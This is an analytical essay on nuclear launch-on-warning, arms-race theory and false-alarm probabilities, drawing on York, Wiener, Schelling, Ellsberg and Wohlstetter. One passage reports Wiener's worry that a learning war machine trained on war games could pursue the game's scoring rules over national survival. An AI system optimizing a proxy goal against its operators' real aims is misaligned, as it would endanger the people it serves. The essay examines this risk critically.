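# Automatic computer control in the nuclear arms race: does speed force reliance on machines?

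## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Automatic computer control in the nuclear arms race means handing decisions about nuclear weapons to machines because people have become too slow to make them. Scientists and statesmen began to warn of it around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building missiles that could travel between the two countries in about half an hour and had begun work on defences against them. The warning was that as weapons grew faster and sensors produced more data, the time for a decision would shrink until only computers could keep up. Much of the argument since then has been about launch on warning, a policy under which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands.

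The best-known American version of the claim dates from 8 April 1970, when Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and then headed research at the Pentagon, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*, York (1970) put the time available for deciding to launch on warning at between a few minutes and perhaps 20. He argued that so little time leaves the decision to a computer, a "pre-programmed President" or a similarly programmed delegate. Nobody would have time to consider the signals or check for a false alarm. The launch would follow a plan that analysts had worked out long before, and the President would have no real part in the decision.

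This was a forecast. The United States had decided to build an antimissile system called Safeguard to protect its Minuteman missiles. York expected Safeguard to disappoint and the Pentagon to look for another way to save the missiles, and launching them early was the surest, quickest and cheapest. He gave no measurement of how long a President needs to judge a warning. He drew the same conclusion for an attack that leaves three minutes and one that leaves 20, but it is much easier to accept for the first.

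York quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to show that Moscow shared the concern. In the summer of 1969 Gromyko had said that the systems for controlling arms were becoming increasingly independent of the people who create them. He said the human brain was "no longer capable of assessing at sufficient speed" the results of so many instruments, and that human decisions ultimately depended on the conclusions of computers. Governments, he added, must not let themselves become captives of events.

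York cut the passage in three places and dated it only to "last Summer". It probably comes from Gromyko's report on foreign policy to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, on 10 July 1969. Zaria Vostoka (1969), a party and government newspaper in Soviet Georgia, covered the debate that followed and printed the resolution of 11 July, in which the deputies approved the government's foreign policy in full. In the debate, Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, said scientists had a patriotic duty to help equip the armed forces with defences that could repel an attack in time.

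Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, described the speech to President Nixon on the day Gromyko gave it, using a summary by the Soviet news agency TASS. He found the tone temperate, saw no advance on arms control and did not mention computers. Gromyko had called the coming talks on limiting strategic arms an exchange of views and had named no opening date. Kissinger also predicted that the administration's opponents would cite Gromyko's mild tone on the talks, and he was sure the Soviets intended this. Nine months later York, who wanted to stop two of the administration's weapons programmes, quoted Gromyko to the Senate. By then the two governments had held a preliminary round and agreed, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to resume in Vienna on 16 April, eight days after York's testimony. Gromyko's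 remarks are weak evidence of how Soviet commanders actually used computers, because he had a diplomatic reason to voice the worry and York had a political reason to repeat it.

A decade earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) had made a more general argument that did not depend on missiles. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, granted that people can in principle come to understand any machine they build, but said they may not do so in time. Over a limited range of tasks, a machine acts far faster than a person, so a person's criticism of its actions may come far too late to help. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to seeing it. He concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to develop in step with its performance.

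Wiener also argued that a person who has the power to stop a machine needs to know when to stop it. He compared the lack of this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't understand what the machine is doing is in a similar state. This is the most useful part of the paper for judging nuclear systems, because it separates the authority to stop a machine from the knowledge needed to decide when to use it.

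Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would come to program "the pushing of the button in a new push-button war", and guessed that automata without the ability to learn were probably already in use. His model was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. A war machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. This danger does not depend on speed, since a machine with the wrong aim is dangerous even when its owners have plenty of time. Similarly, a character in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation* predicted that once the sides in an arms race could no longer improve their weapons, they would replace their commanders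 with ever larger strategy machines.

### Missiles, defences and the time they leave

A ballistic missile fires its engines only during the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase. It then coasts, mostly above the atmosphere, until its warhead falls on the target. Some missiles carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. A submarine can approach the enemy's coast before firing its ballistic missiles, so their flight may last only 10 or 15 minutes, or less against a target near the sea.

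Both countries housed many of their land-based missiles in silos, underground concrete shafts with heavy lids. A silo protects its missile well against anything but a close hit. York assumed that a typical silo could withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. He estimated that a 200-kiloton warhead would have a 95% chance of destroying such a silo if its typical miss was about an eighth of a nautical mile (230 metres). The usual public estimate for American missiles at the time was twice that distance. Because silos do not move, their missiles become less safe each time the other side improves its aim.

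Strategists care less about how many nuclear weapons a state owns than about how many would be left after an attack. A second-strike force is the weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. York described the standard of his day as a force that could, after a surprise attack, destroy a large fraction of the enemy's population and industry. Submarines hidden at sea meet that standard more easily than missiles in silos do.

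A state that fears an attack on its missile silos has two broad choices. It can ride out the attack, absorbing the first strike and then deciding on retaliation with whatever has survived. Or it can launch on warning, which York broke into three actions: detect the enemy's launch, analyse the data to find out whether the attack endangers one's own missiles, and, if it does, launch them before the warheads arrive. Many writers use "launch under attack" for the same thing, but some officials reserve that phrase for a launch after better confirmation or after the first nuclear explosions. A common form of confirmation is dual confirmation, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, to agree before anyone believes the warning.

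The time available for a decision is the flight time minus the time sensors and staff need to detect and confirm the attack, and minus the time needed for the order to reach the crews and the missiles to leave their silos. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these two stages takes five minutes. A 30-minute flight then leaves 20 minutes to decide, which is York's upper figure, while a 12-minute flight from a submarine leaves two minutes.

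The same arithmetic shows that faster technology can leave more time for a decision. In the early 1950s, according to York, American planners expected about 15 minutes' notice before enemy warheads landed, so engineers designed Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, to launch less than 15 minutes after the order. That would have left a President next to no time to deliberate. Titan II, with propellants that could stay in its tanks, and Minuteman, with solid fuel, took less time to launch, which gave a government that much more time to decide. Satellites add further time because they can detect the heat of a missile's engines during the boost phase, while ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon.

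Antimissile systems put a much heavier load on computers. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system combines radars, computers and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads or, in some designs, missiles still rising. In 1955 the US Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether a defence could hit one warhead at a time, and Bell answered that advances in radar, electronic computing, nuclear explosives and rocketry had made this feasible. By early 1958, York recalled, a Pentagon committee had pointed out how an attacker could foil such a defence with decoys, chaff, fuel tank fragments and extra warheads. The defence then has to distinguish the warheads from the other objects while all of them are falling, which people could not do without computers.

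The Soviet government was publicly enthusiastic about such defences for most of the 1960s. In January 1960 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, said that nobody could yet destroy a ballistic missile in flight, but in October 1961 he announced that Soviet science had solved the problem (CIA, *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems*, 1967). The agency's analysts warned that such claims were probably somewhat exaggerated. About eight and a half years after the announcement, York estimated that the Soviet Union had deployed about 70 interceptors, all of them around Moscow. A Soviet diplomat recalled a lunch in January 1964 at which William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, proposed that both countries give up large antimissile systems (reproduced in Nazarkin, 2021). The Soviet view then was that defence was moral and offence immoral. By the time the Soviet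 government agreed to negotiate about both together, each side's defences had given the other a reason to add warheads.

The interceptors of that period carried nuclear warheads, so a computer that fired one by itself would have used a nuclear weapon. But firing at an incoming warhead is different from firing at a country, and evidence that machines control interceptors does not show whether machines or people control strikes on countries.

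### The claim in five steps

York, Gromyko and Wiener each stated part of a longer argument. In full it runs as follows:

1. New weapons shorten the time between the first sign of an attack and the last moment for a response.
2. People cannot process and judge the data in that time.
3. Machines therefore take over.
4. The same pressure pushes both sides in the same direction.
5. War by error becomes more likely.

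The weakest step in the argument is the "therefore". A short flight time sets a deadline only for a government that insists on launching before the warheads land. A government prepared to ride out the attack can take hours or days to respond, however fast the missiles fly, provided that enough weapons survive and someone with authority is alive and able to reach them. The deadline comes from having vulnerable weapons and a vulnerable command, combined with a policy of launching before they are destroyed. York himself recognized this and wanted both countries to design their forces so that neither had to adopt launch on warning. If he was right that governments could do so, speed alone does not force anyone to rely on machines.

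The claim that people cannot process the data is also ambiguous, because it can refer to calculation or to judgement. No one could turn raw radar echoes into the paths of a hundred objects, even if the missiles took a week to arrive. Computers do that work because of the quantity of data as much as the hurry. Deciding whether the objects are an attack, and what to do about it, requires judgement of a kind that people exercise within a few minutes in other emergencies, sometimes well. Gromyko's remark was mainly about the calculation, while York's was about the judgement. Proof that a warning centre cannot work without computers would therefore confirm Gromyko's remark but leave York's conclusion open.

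York thought the Soviet Union would feel the pressure more than the United States because it kept a far larger share of its deterrent in fixed positions on land, and those were the weapons that greater American accuracy threatened. But states under the same pressure may respond differently. One might launch early, while another might send its missiles to sea or bury its command posts deeper. Only a comparison of what each side built can show whether they responded in the same way.

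Using machines does not necessarily lead to war by error. A tired officer with four minutes to decide may make a worse mistake than a computer would, and a computer that filters out false signals may prevent one. Haste could raise the risk even without automation, because it leaves less time to check. Strategists use the term strategic stability to mean that neither side gains by striking first or by acting in haste during a crisis. Automation might damage or help preserve that stability, depending on which task the machine performs.

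### Four degrees of automation

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures that a state uses to order the use of its nuclear weapons or to prevent it. Machines can be used at several points in this system, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these uses as the same.

At the lowest degree, machines process data. A computer turns signals from a radar or satellite into tracks, calculates where each object came from and where it will land, and displays the results for people to interpret. A fault at this level can still mislead them badly, since they see only what the machine has prepared.

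At the next degree, a machine produces an assessment or a recommendation, such as a warning that an attack is under way, perhaps with a level of confidence, or a ranking of possible responses. A person can still reject the output, but how freely depends on time, training and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgement should count against it. Gromyko's statement describes this degree of reliance, in which people still make the decisions but depend on what computers have concluded. Wiener's operator, who has the switch but lacks the knowledge, is in the same position.

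A higher degree of reliance is launch by people who follow a preset rule. If certain sensors agree and certain conditions hold, the President gives the order or the crew turns its keys. This is York's "pre-programmed President". It keeps a human in the loop in the usual sense, that a person must take a positive action before anyone can use a weapon, but that person may have nothing left to decide. It differs from advice in that nobody expects the person to refuse. This degree is the hardest to recognise from outside, because a written procedure may look the same whether or not a President would feel able to depart from it.

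Predelegation, which often comes up in the same discussions, is authority that a leader gives subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It moves the decision to another person, who may have a rigid script or wide discretion. A general with discretion and an hour to think is not acting automatically, whether or not it is wise to give a general that power.

The highest degree is automatic launch, which a machine triggers with no human decision after the warning. People still chose the conditions and switched the system on, perhaps years earlier or perhaps that morning, but they cannot take new facts into account once the signals arrive. York's objection to plans made in calm offices by people far from the event therefore applies to both automatic launch and the preset rule, though a person following a rule can break it.

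All four degrees assume that people wrote the rule. Wiener's learning machine is harder to place on the scale because it would form its own policy from war games. The officers who relied on it might not know the rule until the machine had acted on it.

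## Theory: why vulnerable missiles reward haste

A government will accept a deadline of a few minutes only if waiting looks more dangerous to it than acting. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, tried to work out when that would be so. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents who both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. Schelling (1980) devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to the question and opened it with an example. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. Even so, each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

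In Schelling's model each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attacks at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. In the model, mutual suspicion does not turn a small chance of attack into a large one. If the chance is 20% on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4, so both wait and the chance of attack stays at 20%. If either side's chance goes above 50%, the other does better to attack, and since both can work this out, both attack at once.

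Calculation alone therefore does not produce a gradual slide into war. Schelling got one by adding an unreliable warning system, which may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given amount of spending, a government can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. When it thinks an attack has become more likely, it requires less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent, now in more danger, lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling called such a system the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of the householder's nerves.

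Both sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but neither gains by doing so alone. Schelling found that two equally trustworthy opponents limited to identical warning systems would do best to agree to have none, if they valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. A less drastic agreement would be hard to enforce, because each side can see the other's radars but not how long the other will wait to be sure. The model works the same way whether a general or a computer applies the standard of evidence. Schelling's argument explains why a government might set that standard dangerously low, but it doesn't show whether the government would have a machine apply it.

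Schelling (1960) came closer to the question of machines in a magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He argued that wars are caused by people's decisions rather than by accidents, though an accident may prompt the decision. Keeping some bombers in the air at all times, for example, might well produce more accidents, but it can also make accidental war less likely, because a government with part of its force safely airborne has less reason to react to an ambiguous warning.

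Launching on warning and building weapons that survive an attack both protect the power to retaliate, but they compete for the same money and call for opposite behaviour when an alarm comes in. Ten years before York's "pre-programmed President", Schelling pointed out that a system able to react in 15 minutes is useless if the person in charge is "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer". A leader's hesitation does no harm if the force can wait, but it becomes a defect for planners to remove if the force has to launch early to survive.

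### The threshold for striking first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, defined a country's "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy attack at which striking first and waiting look equally good. The country strikes if the probability of attack is above this threshold and waits if it is below.

Suppose that being struck first costs a country 100, striking first costs it 60, and no war costs it nothing. Its leaders put the chance that the enemy will strike at *p*. If they wait, their expected cost is 100*p*. If they strike, the cost is 60 whatever the enemy had intended. Striking is cheaper when 100*p* is greater than 60, so the threshold is *p* = 0.6. With peace set at zero, the general rule is:

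threshold = cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first

A country loses 60 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first, because a first strike destroys enemy weapons that would otherwise have landed on the attacker. If both countries moved their weapons to submarines and other places where most would survive, the enemy could retaliate almost as heavily after a surprise attack as it could have struck beforehand, and the loss from striking first would rise to 95. The threshold would then rise to 0.95, so leaders would have to be nearly certain that an attack was coming before striking first became the better choice.

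This is why the vulnerability of weapons matters so much when an alarm sounds. Warning systems regularly produce ambiguous signals, and Ellsberg feared that if the threshold were low enough, an attack could be a rational response to one. A signal that raised *p* to 0.7 for ten minutes would justify war in the first version of the example but fall far short of the threshold in the second.

Adding weapons can increase the risk of a first strike. Ellsberg considered a plan to put American medium-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first. But they would do great damage if the United States fired them first. In the example, the Soviet loss from being struck first might rise from 100 to 120 while the loss from striking first stayed at 60, which would lower the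 Soviet threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. Soviet leaders would also see that the United States now had more to gain from a first strike, so their estimate of *p* would rise.

The numbers are invented, and there is no way to measure *p*. A leader who thinks any nuclear war would end the country might put striking first at 98 even with every missile in a vulnerable silo, and would then almost never see a reason to strike. The example also includes only one decision. A government whose weapons will survive can wait an hour, find out more and decide again, so the example understates the value of such weapons.

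### Procedures that force a decision

Schelling returned to the danger in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Attacking first, or retaliating quickly, can be a great advantage in war, and he called this premium on haste "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces" (quoted on the book-notes site Athenarium). His main example was the mobilisations of 1914. The Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it…* (2026) reproduces his account. The continental powers relied on railways and army reserves to get their forces to the frontier before the enemy did. Once the trains were moving, any pause would have thrown the timetable into confusion, and the steps that prepared a country for war were also the steps that would start one. Russia could mobilise against Austria alone without threatening Germany, but this would have left it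 exposed to a German attack because it could not turn a partial mobilisation into a full one.

Schelling saw the same problem in the nuclear forces of his own day. Bombers that take off on warning burn fuel and tire their crews, so if their commanders recall them, they return less ready and more vulnerable than before. Some early missiles used refrigerated fuel and could not stay ready indefinitely once fuelled, so a leader who ordered the fuelling might soon have to choose between using them and losing their readiness. These limits on time and fuel involve no computer, but they can put as much pressure on a leader as a machine's recommendation. Some of what York blamed on electronic warning would therefore arise in any force that cannot safely wait.

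Schelling, as quoted by Isegoria, wanted both sides to have weapons that did not have to be launched first to escape destruction, so that each could follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." He also gave an argument against making the balance too stable, which is that governments might start more small wars and crises if these carried no risk of escalating. He wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes the passengers more careful. This argument supports tolerating some danger in the relationship as a whole, but it gives little reason to put that danger in the few minutes after an alarm.

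### Launch on warning in the same arithmetic

A country that fires its silo missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive leaves only empty silos to hit. If the enemy expects this, attacking the silos no longer reduces the retaliation it faces, and its loss from striking first rises from 60 towards 95. In theory, the policy deters a first strike about as well as a fleet of submarines at a fraction of the price, which is why York expected the Pentagon to be drawn to it.

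The danger of the policy is that a launch on a false warning is itself a first strike. Let *a* be the amount by which the policy lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate enemy attack, and *e* the yearly chance that it leads to a launch by mistake. With the losses assumed in the example, the policy reduces the expected yearly loss from deliberate attack by 100*a* and adds 95*e* from mistaken launches. It is worth having only if *e* is less than about 1.05 times *a*, which means it has to prevent roughly as many wars as it starts. If a deliberate attack was already very unlikely, perhaps because the country also has submarines, *a* is tiny and even a very small rate of error cancels the gain.

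Launch on warning becomes more dangerous when the enemy adopts it too, because each country is then exposed to the other's mistakes as well as its own. York made this point to the senators in 1970. He said a launch-on-warning system needs a "hair trigger" so that it responds in time and a "stiff trigger" so that it doesn't fire by accident. He asked whether Soviet engineers could reconcile the two and how good their computers were at recognising false alarms. The United States could not ensure that the answers were favourable, yet its security would depend on them.

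The policy also deters an enemy only to the extent that the enemy believes in it. If a government is known to distrust its own sensors, its opponent may gamble that it will wait too long. That gives leaders a reason to make their response sound more automatic than it is, as Nikita Khrushchev did in 1959 when he warned that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent in tanks. It also gives them a reason to actually remove the hesitation.

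### York's spiral

So far this section has taken the number of vulnerable weapons as given. York's testimony described how that number grows, with actual weapons and figures. The idea of an arms race spiral was already familiar. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, had written in his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that each country was running an arms race with itself, creating "twin spirals of invention and production".

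By York's account, the first turns took place inside the United States. Around 1960, progress on Nike Zeus, the Army's antimissile project, and signs of a large Soviet effort led American missile designers to look for ways through a defence. One was to scatter several warheads around a single target, an idea engineers soon developed into the MIRV. York said that the invention owed little to careful analysis or Soviet provocation. He thought the missile designers were solving a problem set by American designers of defences, and that they liked the MIRV partly because it was complicated enough to show off their skill.

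By 1965 Soviet work on a missile defence had gone far enough that the United States decided to deploy MIRVs (several separately targeted warheads on one missile) to make sure its missiles would get through. This would aim around 5,000 more warheads at the Soviet Union, which York compared with the 70 or so interceptors around Moscow. Even if every interceptor worked, which he doubted, they would stop only 1.4% of the added warheads. He ranked the Moscow system among the most counter-productive moves in history.

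The Soviet Union then began testing a payload of three five-megaton warheads for its large SS-9 missile. York thought the American programme had probably prompted these tests. In 1969 American defence officials concluded that these warheads would threaten the Minuteman silos and that the country needed Safeguard to protect them. Soviet defences had led to American MIRVs, which led to Soviet MIRVs, which in turn led to American defences.

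MIRVs on fixed missiles raise the reward for striking first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one, so a first strike leaves it worse off in the missile count. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy three, which carry nine warheads between them.

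American officials told York's audience that American MIRVs did not threaten silos because the warheads were small. York replied that accuracy matters far more than explosive power against a silo, because a threefold gain in accuracy makes up for a 25-fold loss of yield. He calculated that missile accuracy, relative to range, had improved 400-fold in 25 years. A cautious Soviet planner would assume another two- or fourfold improvement and conclude that the American warheads, too, would soon be able to destroy silos.

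York applied the same reasoning to a defence against a third country. To stop 50 to 100 Chinese missiles, the United States might need thousands of interceptors, because China could aim all its missiles at one small area and the defence would have to cover every area. To retaliate after an American first strike, the Soviet Union would then have to plan on getting its surviving weapons past those interceptors.

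Only some missile defences have this effect. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling judged them by whether they increased or reduced the advantage of striking first. A defence of silos saves weapons for retaliation, so the enemy would suffer more if it attacked. A defence of cities may work badly against a full attack but well against the few missiles that survive a first strike. If it cut the owner's loss from striking first from 60 to 30, while the loss from being struck first stayed at 100, the owner's threshold for striking first would drop to 0.3. By Schelling's test, the case for Safeguard as a defence of silos was stronger than York allowed, if the system worked.

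### The case against a simple race

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whose 1950s RAND studies had drawn attention to the vulnerability of American bombers, made the strongest challenge to the idea of an arms spiral. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) complained that nobody had said whether budgets, launchers, warheads, explosive power or quality were supposed to be racing. His two articles set off a long public argument, which the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts.

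*Rivals, But No "Race"* disputes the usual theory that American planners exaggerated future Soviet forces and then overbuilt to match them. Wohlstetter checked 51 forecasts that two secretaries of defense gave Congress about Soviet missiles and bombers. In 49 cases the Soviet Union ended up with more than the middle of the forecast range, and in 42 with more than the top of it. American effort had not spiralled either. In 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from peaks of over $19 billion between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the stockpile had once been two and a half times what it was in 1972. The number of offensive warheads grew by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, but their average yield fell to less than a quarter of what it had been.

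Wohlstetter also gave an example of the United States building less because it expected a larger Soviet force. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, cited the growth of Soviet offensive forces as his reason for not building a heavy missile defense of American cities.

These figures refute the idea of a general American spiral up to the early 1970s, but they are weaker evidence against the chain of events York described. York claimed that American officials reacted to a Soviet defence, and forecasts of Soviet missile numbers do not test that. Wohlstetter's weapons data stop in 1972, before most of the 5,000 extra warheads arrived. He also accepted that Soviet spending had risen steadily while American spending fell, so his evidence for restraint covers only one of the two countries.

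The two men also disagreed about whether the United States had become less secure, but both were right, because they were measuring different things. York counted how many Americans a Soviet attack could kill, which rose from tens of millions in the early 1950s to 100 million or more by 1970. Wohlstetter looked at how many American weapons would survive such an attack, and found great improvement since the mid-1950s, when the bombers had stood unprotected at a few bases. Schelling had already observed that measures against surprise attack protect weapons rather than people, and the question of haste depends on whether the weapons survive.

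Wohlstetter's most useful argument on that question is that the United States used a faster weapon to make its forces safer. Long-range rockets raised the speed of attack from about 500 to 13,000 miles per hour, and a planner in the 1950s might reasonably have called them destabilising by nature. But the United States put its rockets in submarines and strong silos, which bombers could not use, and in his view this made a "hair-trigger response unnecessary". He was judging the results of his own advice, since he had recommended this kind of protection, and he wrote before accurate MIRVs had undermined the silos. The submarines still support his argument, because they gave the government more time even though rockets were much faster than bombers.

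Nearly half a century later, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) took up the case again in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group. They accepted that the two countries influenced each other but rejected the belief that American programmes drove the competition and American restraint would have ended it. They found no evidence that restraint on one side had produced restraint on the other. Several of the former officials they interviewed cited Harold Brown, the defense secretary who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

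York was one of the people they had in mind. In a passage from *Race to Oblivion* (1970), reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he wrote that unilateral American decisions had set the rate and scale of most steps in the race. But Trachtenberg and colleagues describe American programmes largely as efforts to preserve deterrence against a massive Soviet build-up. That is also an account of action and reaction, with the Soviet Union moving first. They rely heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the American policies under dispute. The most balanced verdict they quote comes from the Pentagon's history of the competition, finished in 1981. Its four authors found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and dismissed sweeping claims about action-reaction cycles, inexorable Soviet designs and the momentum of technology.

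### The ABM Treaty as a test

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. The United States finished its Safeguard site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, while the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. If defences had been driving the growth in warheads, that growth should have slowed.

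The United States kept deploying MIRVs after the ABM treaty ruled out the large Soviet defence they were officially meant to get through, and it roughly doubled its strategic warheads during the 1970s. The Soviet Union began fielding MIRVs in the middle of the decade. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. York could fairly answer that he had told the Senate to stop both ABMs and MIRVs, and that he had called the effect of defences a ratchet, which pushes numbers up and does not let them down. But because warheads kept multiplying after defences were given up, the treaty years cannot show that defences caused the growth. They don't prove Brown's point either, because the United States gave up defences in this period without cutting its warheads.

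The withdrawal gives a second test, and for more than a decade the number of warheads supported the critics. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty in June 2002 to build defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea. By York's reasoning about a defence aimed at China, Russia should have responded with many more warheads. Instead, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to reduce deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side, and a further treaty in 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550.

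Russia did react in other ways. The day after the withdrawal, it renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, and it kept its missiles that carried them. This weakens an example that Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, gave to Trachtenberg and colleagues. Miller pointed out that Russia had not followed suit when the United States took the multiple warheads off its own land-based missiles, but by then the United States had left the treaty on which Russia had made that step conditional. In 2018 Putin presented a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. He had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, and Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s. Still, these weapons make most sense against an opponent with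 missile defences.

A 1995 Pentagon-sponsored study, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite against the spiral, fits both episodes better than either side's general theory. It concluded that Soviet leaders responded to improvements in the quality of American weapons, but that the number they built depended mainly on the needs of their own arms industry. The kind of weapon affects decision time more than the number does. MIRVs in silos increase the reward for haste, but a torpedo that takes many hours to cross an ocean can only be used to retaliate and doesn't reduce the time anyone has to decide.

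### Vulnerable commanders

All these models treat a country as a single player that survives the first strike. But real weapons need an order to fire, and an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their communications may prevent a response from submarines that the attacker could never find. Suppose an attacker facing a well-protected force believes it has an even chance of paralysing the enemy's command. By striking first, it loses 20 if the attempt works and 95 if it fails, or 57.5 on average. The threshold therefore drops from 0.95 to just under 0.6, slightly below its level with vulnerable silos. Surviving missiles remove the pressure for haste only if someone who can order their use also survives.

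Speed matters where forces or commanders are vulnerable, and governments have some control over how vulnerable they are. They can bury command posts, put leaders in aircraft, give authority to subordinates in advance, or arrange for a machine to act if all the commanders are dead. Nothing in Schelling's or Ellsberg's reasoning favours the machine over the other remedies. Their arguments also leave out what each remedy costs and whether a government would trust it. Polaris submarines, as Schelling noted, were expensive compared with other missiles, and the extra money paid for a better chance of surviving an attack. A country that cannot afford such a fleet, or will not trust its captains with live weapons far from home, may find early launch the cheapest protection available, and its leaders will then have only a few minutes to decide.

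## Risk models: false alarms against missed attacks

A leader with a few minutes to respond to an alarm has to judge whether it is true, and any rule for judging can accept a false alarm or dismiss a real attack. In *York Testifies on ABM*, York (1969) applied his image of a hair trigger and a stiff trigger to the Safeguard antimissile system, ten months before his Senate testimony. He told a House subcommittee that Safeguard would have to stand ready for years and then fire at exactly the right second after only minutes of warning, yet never fire on a false alarm or without permission from the highest authority. York called these requirements contradictory and said the conflict was bound to make the system less reliable.

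York told the House that offensive missiles need not face this conflict, because a missile used for retaliation does not have to be launched at a moment the attacker chooses. Launch on warning gives up that freedom, so in 1970 he could use the same image against it. According to *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in the American magazine Science for the People, York thought in 1969 that the policy was "technically viable" but feared what it would lead to after a false alarm or a small or accidental Soviet attack.

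York's trigger is a threshold. Sensors and computers measure how closely the signals resemble an attack, and the alarm sounds when the measure passes a set level. A lower level means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, which is the trade-off in Schelling's model. A better sensor can reduce both errors, although Marsh (1985) treated the trade-off as unavoidable in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

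The right threshold for an alarm also depends on the response it triggers. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models the warnings before Pearl Harbor and finds that warning Oahu was worthwhile even though an attack there looked unlikely, because a missed attack would do so much damage. But a base can stand down after a false alarm and bombers can turn back, while a missile can't. A signal strong enough to justify sending up bombers may therefore be far too weak to justify firing missiles.

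### How often an alarm is true

When attacks are rare, even an excellent sensor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, that sensors catch 99% of attacks, and that one serious false alarm occurs each year. In 1,000 such years there would be about one attack, which the sensors would almost certainly catch, and 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about 0.1% of the time. In general:

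odds that an alarm is real = (chance of attack × share of attacks detected) ÷ number of false alarms expected in the same period

Dual confirmation shrinks the denominator of this fraction. Suppose a second, independent kind of sensor also catches 99% of attacks and falsely agrees with the first in only one false alarm out of 1,000. In 1,000 years, there would then be about one doubly confirmed false alarm and about one doubly confirmed attack. Such an alarm would be 500 times as likely to be real as an alarm from one sensor, but a President would still face about even odds that it was false. The two sensors together would also catch only 98% of attacks and take longer to do it.

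In a crisis the chance of attack is higher. Suppose it is 1% over a month, while false alarms still average one a year. The table shows how often an alarm would be real in each case. The last column assumes that the sensors are not independent and that the second confirms one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms.

| | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors that often share errors |
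|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| Crisis month | 11% | 99% | 54% |

In a crisis, an alarm confirmed by two sensors is almost certainly real if their errors are independent, but if they share errors, the chance that it is real is little better than 50%. In Ellsberg's example with vulnerable silos, leaders would strike if they put the chance of attack above 60%, so whether the sensors are independent could decide whether there is a war.

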